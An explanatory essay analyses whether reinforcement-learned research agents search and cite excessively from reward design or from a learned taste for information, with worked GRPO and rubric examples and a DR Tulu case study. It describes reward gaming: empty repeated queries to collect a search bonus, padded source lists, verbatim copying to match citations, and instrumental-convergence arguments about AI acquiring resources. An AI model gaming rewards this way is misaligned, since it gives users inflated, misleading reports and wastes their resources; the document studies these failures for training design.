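# Do research agents rewarded for thoroughness want more information, or only produce more output?

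## How research agents work and how their reports are scored

A research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages over many turns and writes an answer with citations. Companies usually offer these agents as "deep research". *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train them, says they can produce either a concise answer to an objective question or a structured, cited report on an open one. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing deep research*, says its early research agent, built on a version of its o3 model, cited each claim in its reports. The company's later guide for developers, *Deep research*, says one report draws on hundreds of sources and takes tens of minutes to produce.

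Once a report gives readers what they asked for, further searches, sources and pages are waste. Researchers and developers have repeatedly seen agents search, cite and write well past that point. Whether these agents want more information in any meaningful sense, or only produce more output because they were scored for it, depends a good deal on how they work and what their trainers reward.

### One question through the loop

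Suppose a town councillor asks an agent whether the town should replace its old sodium street lamps with LEDs. The agent begins by thinking, which means writing working notes. It notes that it needs the energy saving, the purchase price, and perhaps the experience of other towns. Next it makes a tool call (a request to an outside tool), here a search query. Software around the model runs the query and adds the results to the model's context, the accumulated text it works from. The agent makes a second tool call to open a result that looks useful, and finds a figure for the saving. It still lacks a price, so it searches again and opens another page. It repeats these steps until it writes the report and attaches citations to its claims.

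*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent against a rubric that grows with what the agent finds. The paper defines the agent's loop by four actions: think, tool, answer and cite. The loop runs until the model picks "answer", so the model decides when to stop, and under this definition nobody else checks whether the evidence is sufficient.

Customers of OpenAI's agent can limit the loop by setting a maximum number of tool calls, which OpenAI describes as the main way to hold down cost and delay. The record of each run lists every action (a search, an opened page, a lookup within a page), so an observer can count them. By contrast, the standard instructions for Search-R1, a widely copied open agent, say that it may search as many times as it wants.

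### Short answers and long reports

Most of this behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists several things an agent can learn this way, including when to search, how to phrase a query and how to use the results. Developers often train the model to imitate examples first. Shao and colleagues fine-tuned their model on about 16,000 transcripts written by GPT-5, partly to pass on common search patterns, so their agent had picked up GPT-5's habits before it received any reward.

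The easiest tasks to grade have one short answer. In *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) retrained Search-R1 on factual questions of this sort and scored it by exact match, where a few lines of code can check whether the agent's answer matches the reference answer.

The councillor's question has no reference answer. Two good reports on street lamps could both be right and have hardly a sentence in common. Shao and colleagues give two reasons why rewards are hard to define here: people rarely spell out what they want from a long answer, and a grader often needs current outside information to judge it. Practice on short answers also doesn't carry over reliably to long ones. Shao and colleagues list average scores on four long-answer benchmarks, including DeepResearch Bench, a public set of open-ended tasks that call for cited reports. Search-R1 averages 14.9,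 against 36.5 for Qwen3-8B, a general model with a simple retrieval step added. The comparison isn't clean, since Search-R1 was built on an older base model, but learning to look things up and reply in a few words evidently hadn't taught it to write reports.

Some developers train on both kinds of task. OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025) describes training tasks that range from questions with known answers to open-ended ones with a rubric, with a reasoning model grading the responses to both.

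### Rubrics and judge models

A rubric stands in for the missing reference answer. It is a list of weighted criteria, written for one question, and a judge model (a second language model that does the scoring) marks the report on each of them. An invented rubric for the street lamps might look like this, with marks for two reports:

| Criterion | Weight | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the energy saving, with a cited figure | 4 | 1 | 1 |
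| Sets the cost against the saving and works out a payback time | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Covers the effect of the new light on sleep and wildlife | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Ends with a recommendation that follows from the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The marks of 0, 0.5 and 1 follow the scheme of Shao and colleagues, and so does the sum:

score = total of (weight × mark) ÷ total of the positive weights

Report A gets (4 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0 + 1 × 1) ÷ 10 = 0.65. Report B, whose author agent made one more search and found something on wildlife, gets 0.85. (The formula divides by the positive weights only, because a rubric may also contain faults with a negative weight, such as copying a page word for word.)

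That sum doesn't include the number of searches or the length of the report. The rubric mostly measures coverage, the share of the required content that a report contains. The agent can't see the rubric while it works. It may lose two points in ten for leaving out wildlife, but it loses none for adding a paragraph on the history of street lighting that no criterion asks for. A trainer who wants short reports has to add a criterion or a penalty for length.

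Good criteria are hard to write. Developers commonly give the question to a strong model or a human annotator and ask what a good report should contain. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *DEEPRUBRIC* that it is seldom clear from a question what evidence exists, so criteria written this way can miss answerable parts of the topic or include poorly supported ones. They instead start from a topic and build a tree of sub-questions, each tied to retrieved documents, then derive both the training question and its rubric from that tree.

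The rubric score is often only part of the reward. Zhu and colleagues add up four terms:

reward = 0.5 × rubric + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

The citation term measures how well the cited sources support each claim, and the search term encourages "sufficient use of retrieval tools". Shao and colleagues also use separate rewards for format, search and citations. These terms matter when inferring an agent's motives from its behaviour. In the street-lamp example, the gain of 0.2 on the rubric adds 0.1 to the total reward. If the search term runs from 0 to 1, as the rubric term does, an agent can gain the same 0.1 by going from no credit for searching to full credit, regardless of what it finds.

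Judge models also make mistakes. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), three judge models marked whether short answers were correct, and they agreed 89.4% of the time. In a separate check, judge decisions matched those of human annotators in 84% of cases. Marking short answers is simpler than deciding whether a recommendation follows from the evidence.

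### How a score changes the agent

An outcome reward is a single score for the final answer or report. A process reward is a score for one step, such as a search or a page visit. The choice of reward determines which actions get credit.

With an outcome reward, the usual method reinforces or discourages everything the agent wrote during an attempt equally, including its notes and queries. Trainers normally leave out the text of retrieved pages, which the agent didn't write. Li and colleagues call this method simple and robust, but slow to credit the early steps that made the difference.

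The most common way of working out the push is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical problems. The model makes several attempts at the same question, 64 in the original experiments, and the training software compares each with the rest of its group:

advantage of an attempt = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

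A positive advantage makes what the agent did in that attempt more likely next time, and a negative one makes it less likely. Take four attempts at the street-lamp question, with the rubric score as the only reward:

| Attempt | Searches | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.65 | −1 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.85 | +1 |
| 3 | 17 | 0.85 | +1 |
| 4 | 6 | 0.65 | −1 |

The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.10. Attempt 3 is attempt 2 with ten useless searches added, and training encourages it exactly as much, including the ten useless searches. In this tiny group, training treats 17 searches no differently from 7, but it discourages both attempts that stopped at six. Over thousands of questions, the agent might learn to search more, even where a single search produced the whole gain.

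Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences in score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on this kind of training, points out that groups with little variation get larger advantages. Had the four scores been 0.84, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.84, the advantages would still have been −1, +1, +1 and −1. A difference of 0.01, which could easily be random variation in a judge model's scoring, can therefore affect training as much as a real improvement.

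Process rewards can distinguish the useful search from the ten useless ones. In the GRPO variant for process rewards, *DeepSeekMath* normalises the score of every step and sets the advantage at each point to the sum of the normalised scores from there on. In their survey, Li and colleagues describe several schemes for search agents. MT-GRPO gives a small reward for a well-formed tool call and another when the retrieved text contains the right answer. StepSearch gives credit for new evidence and subtracts for overlap with what earlier searches found. Li and colleagues also warn that frequent step rewards can lead agents to game them or to avoid tools altogether. They consider designs more stable when they put the final outcome first and tightly limit the number of actions.

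Trainers can also discourage searches within an outcome reward. R1-Searcher++, another method in the survey, gives a bonus to the correct attempts in the group that made the fewest outside calls. Such a bonus would have given attempts 2 and 3 in the table above different rewards.

### Three kinds of excess

Over-searching means searching when the model can already answer correctly without it, when no search can help, or after the agent has found enough evidence. Xie and colleagues measure it across many questions, because on a single question an agent may be right by luck or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads. They identify over-searching where more searches add little or nothing to the share of correct responses while the cost keeps growing. When they raised the number of searches available to OpenAI's o4-mini from 0 to 19, its accuracy on answerable questions jumped with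 the first search, peaked at around seven and then stayed flat, while the cost per correct response rose throughout.

For a long report, it is much harder to tell which searches were worthwhile, because there is no point at which the report becomes correct. The value of another search depends on the reader, or on a rubric that somebody wrote. Even for short answers, the raw amount of searching can mislead. Xu and colleagues found that attempts with more retrieved text had lower accuracy, but they acknowledge possible confounding factors. For example, hard questions plausibly lead to both more searches and more errors, so the extra reading may not have caused the lower accuracy.

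Source padding means adding sources or citations that give the reader no further support for any claim. If five articles all repeat one manufacturer's figure for the energy saving, citing all five makes the figure look better established than it is. A long source list isn't necessarily padding. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) compares two versions of a search agent, one trained by GRPO on outcome rewards alone and one whose reward also depended on meeting criteria backed by citations. The second cited more web pages and also met more of the criteria. Some rise was to be expected, since meeting the criteria was rewarded, but the extra pages did come with extra content. An outcome reward doesn't always lead to more searching. The agent trained on outcomes alone made fewer tool calls as training went on, and it tended to settle on an answer from the last few links of the question without checking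 the other conditions.

Inflated output means a longer report or source list without a matching gain in evidence or quality. Source padding inflates output when it lengthens the list, but either can occur without the other, and neither requires over-searching. An agent might run forty searches on street lamps and give the councillor half a page with three well-chosen sources. It might run two searches and cite the same article after every sentence, or write four thousand words around a single good source, mostly on matters the councillor never raised.

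## Four explanations of extra searching, and the observations that would separate them

The terms "over-searching", "source padding" and "inflated output" describe what an agent did but don't explain why. An agent might have run the same forty searches on street lamps because searching was rewarded, because it had come to want to look things up, or because it couldn't tell that it already had what it needed. The way trainers score reports can produce the extra searching even if the agent has no desire to look things up.

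### How scoring can make a finite report open-ended

At some point, another source won't change the councillor's decision about the lamps, but the scored version of the task may have no such point.

A coverage score rises with every criterion the report meets, up to a maximum of 1 when it meets them all, and the formula sets no lower score as enough. The agent can't see the rubric, so it never learns whether it has met every criterion.

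A reward that consists of the rubric score alone also has no penalty for searching, so the ten useless searches in the street-lamp example did not lower that attempt's reward. A human researcher who spends another afternoon in the library loses that time for other things. Trainers can cap the number of tool calls, and the context eventually fills up, but a cap gives the agent no reason to stop before reaching it.

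GRPO then compares each attempt with the others at the same question. Suppose an agent makes eight attempts, of which four score 0.90 and four score 0.92. The mean is 0.91 and the standard deviation is 0.01, so the advantages are:

(0.90 − 0.91) ÷ 0.01 = −1

(0.92 − 0.91) ÷ 0.01 = +1

A reader satisfied with 90% coverage would accept any of the eight reports, yet training makes half of them less likely. If the other attempts had scored 0.50, a score of 0.90 would have received a large positive advantage. As the agent improves, the group mean rises, so training may encourage a report in the first week and discourage the same report in the third.

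This pressure towards more coverage stops once all of an agent's responses satisfy every criterion in its rubrics, unless the trainers add criteria during training, as Shao and colleagues do. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) points out that a group of attempts contributes nothing to training if they all receive the same rubric score, however high that score is. In the runs it analyses, such ties almost always arose because every response already satisfied every criterion.

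Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of the advantages but not their signs. Without it, the eight advantages would be −0.01 and +0.01, a hundred times smaller. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) observes that with only two attempts in a group, the division discards everything except which attempt scored higher. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) reports that dropping the division improved both the quality and the variety of responses when a noisy model supplied the scores, but made little difference when the rewards were sparse and free of noise.

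The GRPO formula also has no term for searching. The four attempts that scored 0.92 push the agent towards more searches only if they included more searches than the other four. If they scored higher because the findings were worded more clearly, training will mostly reinforce the wording.

### When it pays to stop

An illustration with invented numbers shows how much depends on the price of a search. Suppose each search finds each missing rubric item with probability 0.2. After n searches an item is still missing with probability 0.8ⁿ, so

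expected coverage after n searches = 1 − 0.8ⁿ

expected gain from the next search = 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ

| Searches made | Expected coverage | Gain from the next search |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2000 |
| 5 | 0.672 | 0.0655 |
| 10 | 0.893 | 0.0215 |
| 11 | 0.914 | 0.0172 |
| 13 | 0.945 | 0.0110 |
| 14 | 0.956 | 0.0088 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.0023 |
| 30 | 0.999 | 0.0002 |

The values in the last column shrink but never reach zero, so an agent that faces no penalty for searching never has a reason to stop. If each search reduces the reward by 0.01, the agent stops after 14 searches, because the fourteenth adds 0.0110 and the fifteenth would add only 0.0088. A reader content with 90% needs 11 searches.

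If each search carries a penalty of c and has a chance p of finding each missing item, the agent should stop once expected coverage passes 1 − c/p. At a penalty of 0.01, that threshold is 0.95. Doubling the penalty to 0.02 lowers it to 0.90, and the agent then stops after 11 searches, where the reader would want it to. A trainer who knew p could set the penalty this way, but in practice nobody knows p. It differs from question to question and presumably falls as the agent finds the easy items and leaves the obscure ones.

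The incentive to keep searching also becomes weak long before it disappears. Suppose the rubric has ten equally weighted items and the agent finds each independently. After 14 searches, luck alone gives coverage a standard deviation of about 0.065, more than seven times the expected gain from a fifteenth search, so an attempt with 15 searches will often score lower than one with 14. Training has to average over a great many attempts before the benefit of the fifteenth search becomes detectable, and a small hidden drawback, such as a report that gets muddled when the context is very long, could easily cancel that benefit. An agent therefore has no reason to stop if extra searches don't lower its score, but it doesn't follow that every agent trained this way will search more and more.

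### What another search is worth

Decision theorists have a way to calculate the value of a search. In *Information Value Theory* (1966), Ronald Howard asked how much a company bidding for a contract should pay a clairvoyant to reveal its rivals' lowest bid. The answer is the company's expected profit with the information minus its expected profit without it, so information that could never change the bid is worth nothing.

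By that standard, a fourth figure for the energy saving is worthless to the councillor if the first three are enough to decide. A search that doesn't help the decision can still raise the score under a rubric. For example, if one criterion covers the effect on wildlife, a search on wildlife raises the score even if the councillor would buy the lamps whatever the agent found.

Martin Weitzman's *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979) added the question of when to stop. In it, Pandora faces several closed boxes. Each holds an unknown prize and costs a fee to open, and she may keep only the best prize she finds. Each box has a reservation price, which is the certain reward that would leave her indifferent between taking it and opening the box. She should open boxes in order from the highest reservation price to the lowest, and stop as soon as her best prize exceeds the reservation price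 of every unopened box.

For a box that holds a prize R with probability p and is otherwise empty, and which costs c to open, he finds

reservation price = R − c/p

With a prize of 1, this is the same expression as the stopping threshold in the coverage illustration. A higher fee or a longer wait for the result lowers the reservation price.

One of Weitzman's examples shows why judging searches by their success rate can be misleading. A firm can develop either of two technologies, or both in turn, but will use only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period and saves 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2, otherwise nothing. At 10% interest per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone only 19.7. Yet the firm does best to try omega first, because a success with omega ends the search. That plan is worth 56.3, compared with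 55.9 for starting with alpha. An agent that opens an unlikely source and finds nothing may therefore still have searched well.

Pandora keeps only one prize, so her problem is more like a question with one short answer than a report. Once she has found the best possible prize, opening another box can't improve her position, even if it is free. In a report, findings add up, so another source can always contribute something. This may partly explain why the agent trained on outcomes alone in *Chaining the Evidence* came to make fewer tool calls, even though its answers were scored. Weitzman also assumes that the contents of the boxes are independent, and he warns that his rule doesn't readily generalise when such assumptions fail. Web pages are often copied from one another.

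He notes in passing that a fee may be negative, in which case it counts as a gain. If every box had a negative fee, Pandora would open them all. The search term in the reward of Zhu and colleagues works like a negative fee as long as further searches raise it.

### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Other researchers have considered what very capable AI systems would do whatever their goals were. In *The Basic AI Drives*, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will share certain drives, which he defined as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the published transcript of his presentation of the paper, he listed the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. He added information in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), where he expected such systems to acquire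 it by trading, spying, breaking in or building better sensors.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He calls this the instrumental convergence thesis. Because better-informed decisions tend to succeed more often, he expects agents to value many kinds of information as a means to their goals. But he notes that much information is irrelevant to an agent's goals, that acquiring information takes time and effort, and that an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

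A footnote in Bostrom's paper describes a case close to that of a research agent that faces no penalty for searching. He imagines a system whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could repeatedly check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each test adds less than the one before, but the system keeps testing and acquiring resources for more tests as long as testing carries no penalty and no other action has a higher expected value. For a research agent, the alternative action is to answer, and it gains nothing by answering sooner if a later answer earns the same reward.

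Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom relies on an intrinsic desire for information. Bostrom says an agent might not value knowledge for its own sake, and he dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug. He points out that people don't normally have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so serves many of their goals. The formal theory of information value also assumes that knowledge has only instrumental value, which Bostrom lists among the theory's idealisations. An intrinsic desire for information would show up as an agent using more resources to get it than Howard's calculation justifies.

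Both arguments assume an agent that can plan to some degree. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and says that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise instrumental reasons. Omohundro allows for any architecture, including neural networks, but assumes that the system has a goal and at least some ability to model the future effects of its actions.

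Howard and Weitzman describe what a decision-maker should do but don't explain how anyone comes to do it. Weitzman's rule is simple to follow once the reservation prices are known, because the searcher only has to compare the best find so far with the highest reservation price among the unopened boxes, and needn't think through every possible sequence. Reinforcement learning could teach an agent a rough version of such a rule by trial and error. On its training questions, the agent would then search about as much as a planner would, without weighing each search against its likely gain.

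### Four explanations

An agent searches instrumentally when it searches because doing so raises its expected score or helps with the task. It may do this by planning, or because training has favoured searches that were rewarded. An agent that makes ten pointless calls to collect a search bonus is still searching instrumentally, because the calls raise its score even though they don't help the reader.

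An agent has a taste for information if it tends to gather information even when it has to give up something to do so and the information improves neither its score nor its work on the task. The sacrifice matters because an agent that gives up nothing by searching may search a lot with no preference either way, so its searching is not evidence of a taste.

In a stopping failure, the agent keeps searching because it can't tell that it already has enough evidence. Its aims may be entirely sensible, and it would stop if it knew it had enough.

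If the explanation is inflated output, the excess is in the writing. The agent runs any extra searches to supply material for a longer report or source list, and it may run no extra searches at all.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same agent. For example, a trainer might reward citations, which leads the agent to pad its source list, and the agent might also be bad at recognising when it has finished. But the table shows that the explanations predict different behaviour in at least some cases.

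| Observation | Instrumental search | Taste for information | Stopping failure | Inflated output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated identical queries | Rare, unless the reward counts calls | Rare, since a repeat brings little that is new | Common | Rare, since a repeat brings no new source to cite |
| A price on searching | Searches fall until gain equals price, the least useful going first | Searches fall, but the agent gives up some score to keep searching | Useful and useless searches fall together | Searches may fall while reports stay long |
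| Credit only for new evidence | Fresh queries replace repeats and end when new evidence runs out | Little change, and searching outlasts the credit | Fewer repeats, but the agent still runs on | More sources if listing them earns the credit |
| Questions without an answer | Short searches if declining to answer pays, long ones if only an answer does | Long searches even if declining pays, drifting to related matters | Long searches even if declining pays, circling the same question | Long replies, with few extra searches |
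| Use of retrieved material | Used if content earns the score, ignored if calls do | Read, but often left out of the report | Early finds used, later ones mostly redundant | Cited freely, with little added support |
| Tasks where searching never earned a reward | Searches only where they help | Searches even where they don't help | Searches run on where it is hard to judge what is enough | Longer answers, no extra searches |
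| Reports when no search is possible | No growth | No growth | No growth | Growth continues |

A repeated query is the clearest sign of a stopping failure. The same query sent to the same search engine returns much the same pages, so an agent that wants information has little reason to repeat it. But an agent rewarded for each call has a strong reason to do so, so interpreting the record of a run requires knowing the reward as well as the queries. Software faults can also cause repeats, since an agent may sensibly retry a query that timed out.

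Putting a price on each search allows a more exact test. In the coverage illustration, a purely instrumental agent facing a price of 0.01 stops after 14 searches. An agent that also values each search at 0.005, whatever the search finds, behaves as if the price were 0.005 and stops after 17. The price of the three extra searches totals 0.030, but they raise expected coverage by only about 0.021, so the agent gives up roughly 0.009 of reward to make them.

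An agent with no such taste could also run seventeen searches because it underestimates its own coverage. The experimenter can separate the two explanations by showing the agent the rubric and its current marks. An agent that only lacked this information should now stop when another search is no longer worth the penalty, while an agent with the taste should still search past that point. It also matters when the penalty is introduced. If the experimenter announces it in the instructions, only an agent that can take a stated penalty into account will respond. If the trainer builds it into the reward, as some do with penalties or bonuses for fewer calls, training will reduce every kind of searching, so a fall in the number of searches is little evidence of why the agent was making them.

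Rewarding only new evidence removes one motive for extra searching, the reward for empty calls. An agent that had been repeating queries for a bonus should switch to new ones and stop when new evidence runs out. Its total searching might even rise for a while, because finding something new is harder than repeating a query. If the agent instead searches too much because it can't tell when to stop, the reward may teach it to vary its queries, but doesn't give it a way to recognise that nothing new is left.

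When a question has no answer, what a long search shows depends on how the scoring treats "I could not find this". If a correct refusal earns nothing, an instrumental agent should use its whole search budget, because any chance of an answer is better than none. Long searches under that rule are therefore not evidence of a taste for information or a failure to stop. They become informative when an early, correct refusal earns full marks. An agent that still keeps searching either can't tell that the search is hopeless or gets something from searching besides the score. Opening more pages about the missing fact fits a stopping failure, while reading about side topics, such as the history of sodium lamps, fits a taste for information.

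How much of the retrieved material an agent uses is weaker evidence of why it searched than it appears. A good searcher following Weitzman's rule will open some boxes and discard what is inside, and a careful researcher reads more than she cites. Unused pages suggest excess mainly when they accumulate late in the run, after the agent already had support for everything in its report. Heavy use doesn't rule out inflated output either, because an agent may cite everything it found and leave the reader no better informed.

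The cleanest test of inflated output is to train the agent without the search tool, using a fixed set of documents and the same rubric. If its reports grow during training just as they did when it could search, a desire for information can't explain the growth, because the agent has no way to get more. The agent might still want more information when it can search, but longer reports would no longer be evidence of that.

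### Can a network have a taste, or only a habit?

Someone might object that the second explanation draws a distinction where there is no real difference. A trained network is a large set of numbers, which training adjusted so that the model is likely to write a search query in certain contexts. One observer may call this a taste and another a learned habit, but both descriptions fit the same numbers, and there is no separate part of the network where a desire would have to be located. Bostrom similarly warns against reading human motives into machines, as when people say that their car didn't want to start.

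The best reply is that we should expect different behaviour from a taste than from a habit, whatever the network is made of. A taste is for the information itself, while a habit is tied to the act of searching. An experimenter can give the agent the pages it would have found. An agent with a taste for what they contain should read them and then search for something else or stop, while one with a habit should send its usual queries anyway. The experimenter can also disable the search tool but leave the same material in a folder that the agent has never had reason to open. A taste for the material should lead the agent to open the folder, but a habit of sending search queries should not.

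The reply doesn't work in every case, because training on many tools and many kinds of task could produce a habit general enough to pass both tests. Calling such a habit a taste does no harm, though, since "taste" here means a disposition and requires no feeling or conscious wish.

Habit is harder to separate from instrumental search, because a habit shaped by reward will look instrumental on any task resembling the training tasks. The two should lead to different behavior on tasks where searching has never earned a reward and doesn't help, but such tasks are difficult to find. Shao and colleagues' agent learned from GPT-5's transcripts before it received any reward, so GPT-5's training may have rewarded a search pattern that the agent's own training never did. To be confident that searching had never earned a reward on some kind of task, an experimenter would need the training history of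 both models, and OpenAI hasn't published GPT-5's in that detail.

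## DR Tulu: training against a rubric that grows with what the agent finds

DR Tulu-8B is a small research agent with about eight billion parameters. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the University of Washington and other institutions trained it directly on long, cited reports. They presented the method at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*. The reward includes a rubric that changes during training and a small bonus for searching, so the case bears on whether either makes an agent search more than it needs to.

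Shao and colleagues doubt that a fixed list of criteria can capture every way a long report might be good or bad, so they let the list change as the agent improves.

### How the rubric changes

For each training question, the method works as follows:

1. Before training, software runs a search on the question itself. A language model reads the results and writes the first criteria, which stay in force throughout. (About 4,000 of the 9,000 or so questions came from a dataset with rubrics of its own, and for those the trainers used the existing rubrics.)
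2. The agent makes eight attempts at the question, using live search tools.
3. A language model reads all eight attempts, including the text each one retrieved, along with the current criteria. It then writes up to five new criteria. Positive ones reward strengths or knowledge that the rubric lacked, and negative ones penalise faults. If the existing criteria already cover everything, it may write none.
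4. A judge model marks the eight reports on the old and new criteria together, and the training software updates the agent by GRPO.
5. The software works out how much the eight marks vary on each of the added criteria. It deletes any on which all the reports scored alike and keeps at most five of the rest, choosing those with the highest variance.

The new criteria take effect immediately, so an attempt can earn marks for a fact that entered the rubric only because that attempt found it. Each question keeps at most five added criteria for its next round, so the rubric changes more than it grows. The final training run lasted 4,000 steps and went through the questions about 14 times, so each question's criteria could change many times.

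### How the target can move

The positive criteria are meant to record the agent's new findings. Judging from the algorithm, they could also keep raising the standard for a good report, but Shao and colleagues didn't test whether this leads to more searching.

Suppose all eight reports on the street lamps meet every original criterion. Under a fixed rubric they would tie, and GRPO would learn nothing from them. But one attempt has also found that warmer-coloured lamps attract fewer insects, and the language model turns this into a new criterion. With the rubric score as the only reward, the advantages depend on how many of the eight reports include the fact:

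| Reports with the fact | Advantage with it | Advantage without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 of 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 of 8 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 of 8 | 0 | none left |

In the top row, seven reports that met every original criterion are now below average, so training discourages them. The weight of the new criterion makes no difference, because the reports tie on everything else and GRPO divides by the standard deviation. As more reports include the fact, the penalty for leaving it out grows. Once all eight include it, the software deletes the criterion. The language model can then write another from something an attempt has found since, which can restart the pressure towards more coverage.

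The new criteria cause this movement, and the deletions contribute little, because a criterion on which all eight reports get the same mark doesn't affect their advantages. Deleting it could even relax the standard, since a later report could leave out the fact it covered without losing marks until the language model wrote the criterion again.

The rubric can change only within limits. The original criteria always stay, and the new ones come from comparing attempts the agent has already made. If the language model writes a criterion that no report meets, every report gets the same mark on it and the software deletes it. The agent therefore never faces a criterion far beyond what at least one of its attempts has achieved.

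A rubric that grows during training also need not lead to more searches. If all eight attempts retrieved the same page about insects and only one reported the relevant fact, training will encourage fuller reports but not more searching.

An agent can satisfy a criterion such as "discusses the effect on wildlife" with a vague paragraph, but to meet one that names a particular finding, it has to know that finding or look it up. Shao and colleagues had a language model count how many criteria specified what a report should contain. The share was 22% for criteria written without a search, 56% for those written from the initial search and 52% for those added during training. The search-based criteria therefore made it harder to earn marks with general remarks, which gave the agent more reason to find evidence.

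### Penalties for padding

The negative criteria discourage longer reports and source lists. Shao and colleagues give two examples of behaviour they want to suppress. An agent might copy retrieved text word for word so that its citations match its claims perfectly. Or it might write one very long paragraph to collect rubric points, then add many irrelevant statements with citations to collect the citation reward. In their announcement of the model, they also mention padding an answer with irrelevant content so that it appears to cover more. They plainly thought their own rewards could encourage these forms of inflated output and source padding.

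Shao and colleagues show a negative criterion working against a different fault, irrelevant code. They trained Qwen3-8B, the model from which they built DR Tulu, on a single request for a survey paper, without search tools. The starting rubric had one criterion, that the survey mention the first paper on its subject. Some responses contained Python code that nobody had asked for. When the rubric could change, the language model revising it added criteria against irrelevant code, and fewer responses contained such code than under the fixed rubric. The method can evidently suppress a fault that the trainers didn't foresee, but Shao and colleagues give no similar counts for padding or surplus citations.

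The negative criteria also have a weakness. The software keeps only criteria on which the reports' scores differ, so it deletes a criterion against padding if all eight reports are equally padded. The language model is also instructed to leave out criteria that apply equally to every response. An agent could therefore escape the penalty if its reports all grew longer together.

These criteria also can't do much about over-searching. The judge model sees the question, the report and the criterion, but not the record of the agent's searches. It can therefore mark down a padded report, but it cannot tell whether the agent made ten useless searches before writing a good one.

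### A bonus for the first three searches

The reward for searching has its own formula:

search reward = min(number of searches ÷ 3, 1)

One search earns a third of the bonus, three earn all of it, and further searches add nothing. Shao and colleagues included the bonus to encourage the agent to gather information over several turns and from diverse sources, and capped it to prevent "unbounded reward accumulation".

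The search bonus has a small weight in the total reward, but DR Tulu doesn't list the figure among its training settings, so we can't calculate how much a search was worth compared with a rubric criterion. The reward for correct formatting also gives some credit for making at least one valid query, so an agent's first search earns credit twice.

The software counts valid, non-empty queries. As Shao and colleagues describe the formula, the queries don't have to differ or find anything, so three copies of one query would earn the full bonus. The training settings allow ten tool calls per attempt, although Shao and colleagues mention a limit of five when they discuss the training curves. Under either limit, a fourth search raises the reward only if it leads to a better report.

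DR Tulu's earlier training on GPT-5's transcripts could also explain the first three searches, apart from the bonus. The trainers' instructions to GPT-5 included the words "at least search four times". GPT-5 followed them loosely, averaging 3.5 tool calls per transcript on questions from a scientific research assistant and 3.1 on questions from a general search service. These two sets made up about nine-tenths of the long-answer transcripts.

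DR Tulu seems to have learned the rule from those transcripts. Its own instructions set no minimum and tell it to answer once it has enough information. Yet in one published example, on how companies report their social responsibility, the agent writes "Ensure at least four searches" in its notes. Later it counts three searches, writes that a paper defining the terms directly would be ideal, and answers anyway. One example can't show how often this happens, but it's hard to see where else but GPT-5 a minimum of four would have come from, since the bonus ends at three.

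An agent that had learned to collect the bonus would make at least three searches, and one that had copied GPT-5 would make three or four, so we can hardly tell them apart by the number of searches alone.

### What happened to the scores

Shao and colleagues report that the agent's average score on four benchmarks for long answers rose from 53.9 to 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Ai2's *DR Tulu 8B*, the page for the released model, lists the score for each benchmark. ScholarQA-CS2 and ResearchQA test summaries of scientific literature, HealthBench covers health questions, and DeepResearch Bench covers general topics.

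| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 | 72.3 | 88.3 |
| HealthBench | 38.1 | 52.8 |
| ResearchQA | 68.5 | 75.7 |
| DeepResearch Bench | 39.0 | 45.4 |

The four scores in the "before" column actually average 54.5, so the gain is closer to 11 points than 12. That is still a large gain. People wrote or checked the rubrics for these benchmarks, so the agent did more than learn to satisfy the criteria generated during its own training. But the comparison is between scores before and after all of the reinforcement learning, so it can't show which part of the reward produced the gain.

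Shao and colleagues found that leaving out the evolving criteria lowered scores by up to 2 points. An earlier version of their paper reports a similar comparison, starting from an intermediate model that scored 54.2. After 650 training steps, the average was 57.3 with only the initial search-based rubric and 58.2 with evolving criteria, so the fixed rubric accounted for about three-quarters of the gain. Shao and colleagues expected the gap to widen with longer training but stopped because of the expense.

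If the changing rubric makes an agent search more, the agent trained with it in that experiment should make more tool calls than the one trained without it. Shao and colleagues compare the two agents' scores but don't report how many searches each made.

Versions of DR Tulu trained with and without the citation reward performed about equally well, averaging 60.6 and 61.2, so the reward evidently didn't cause most of the improvement.

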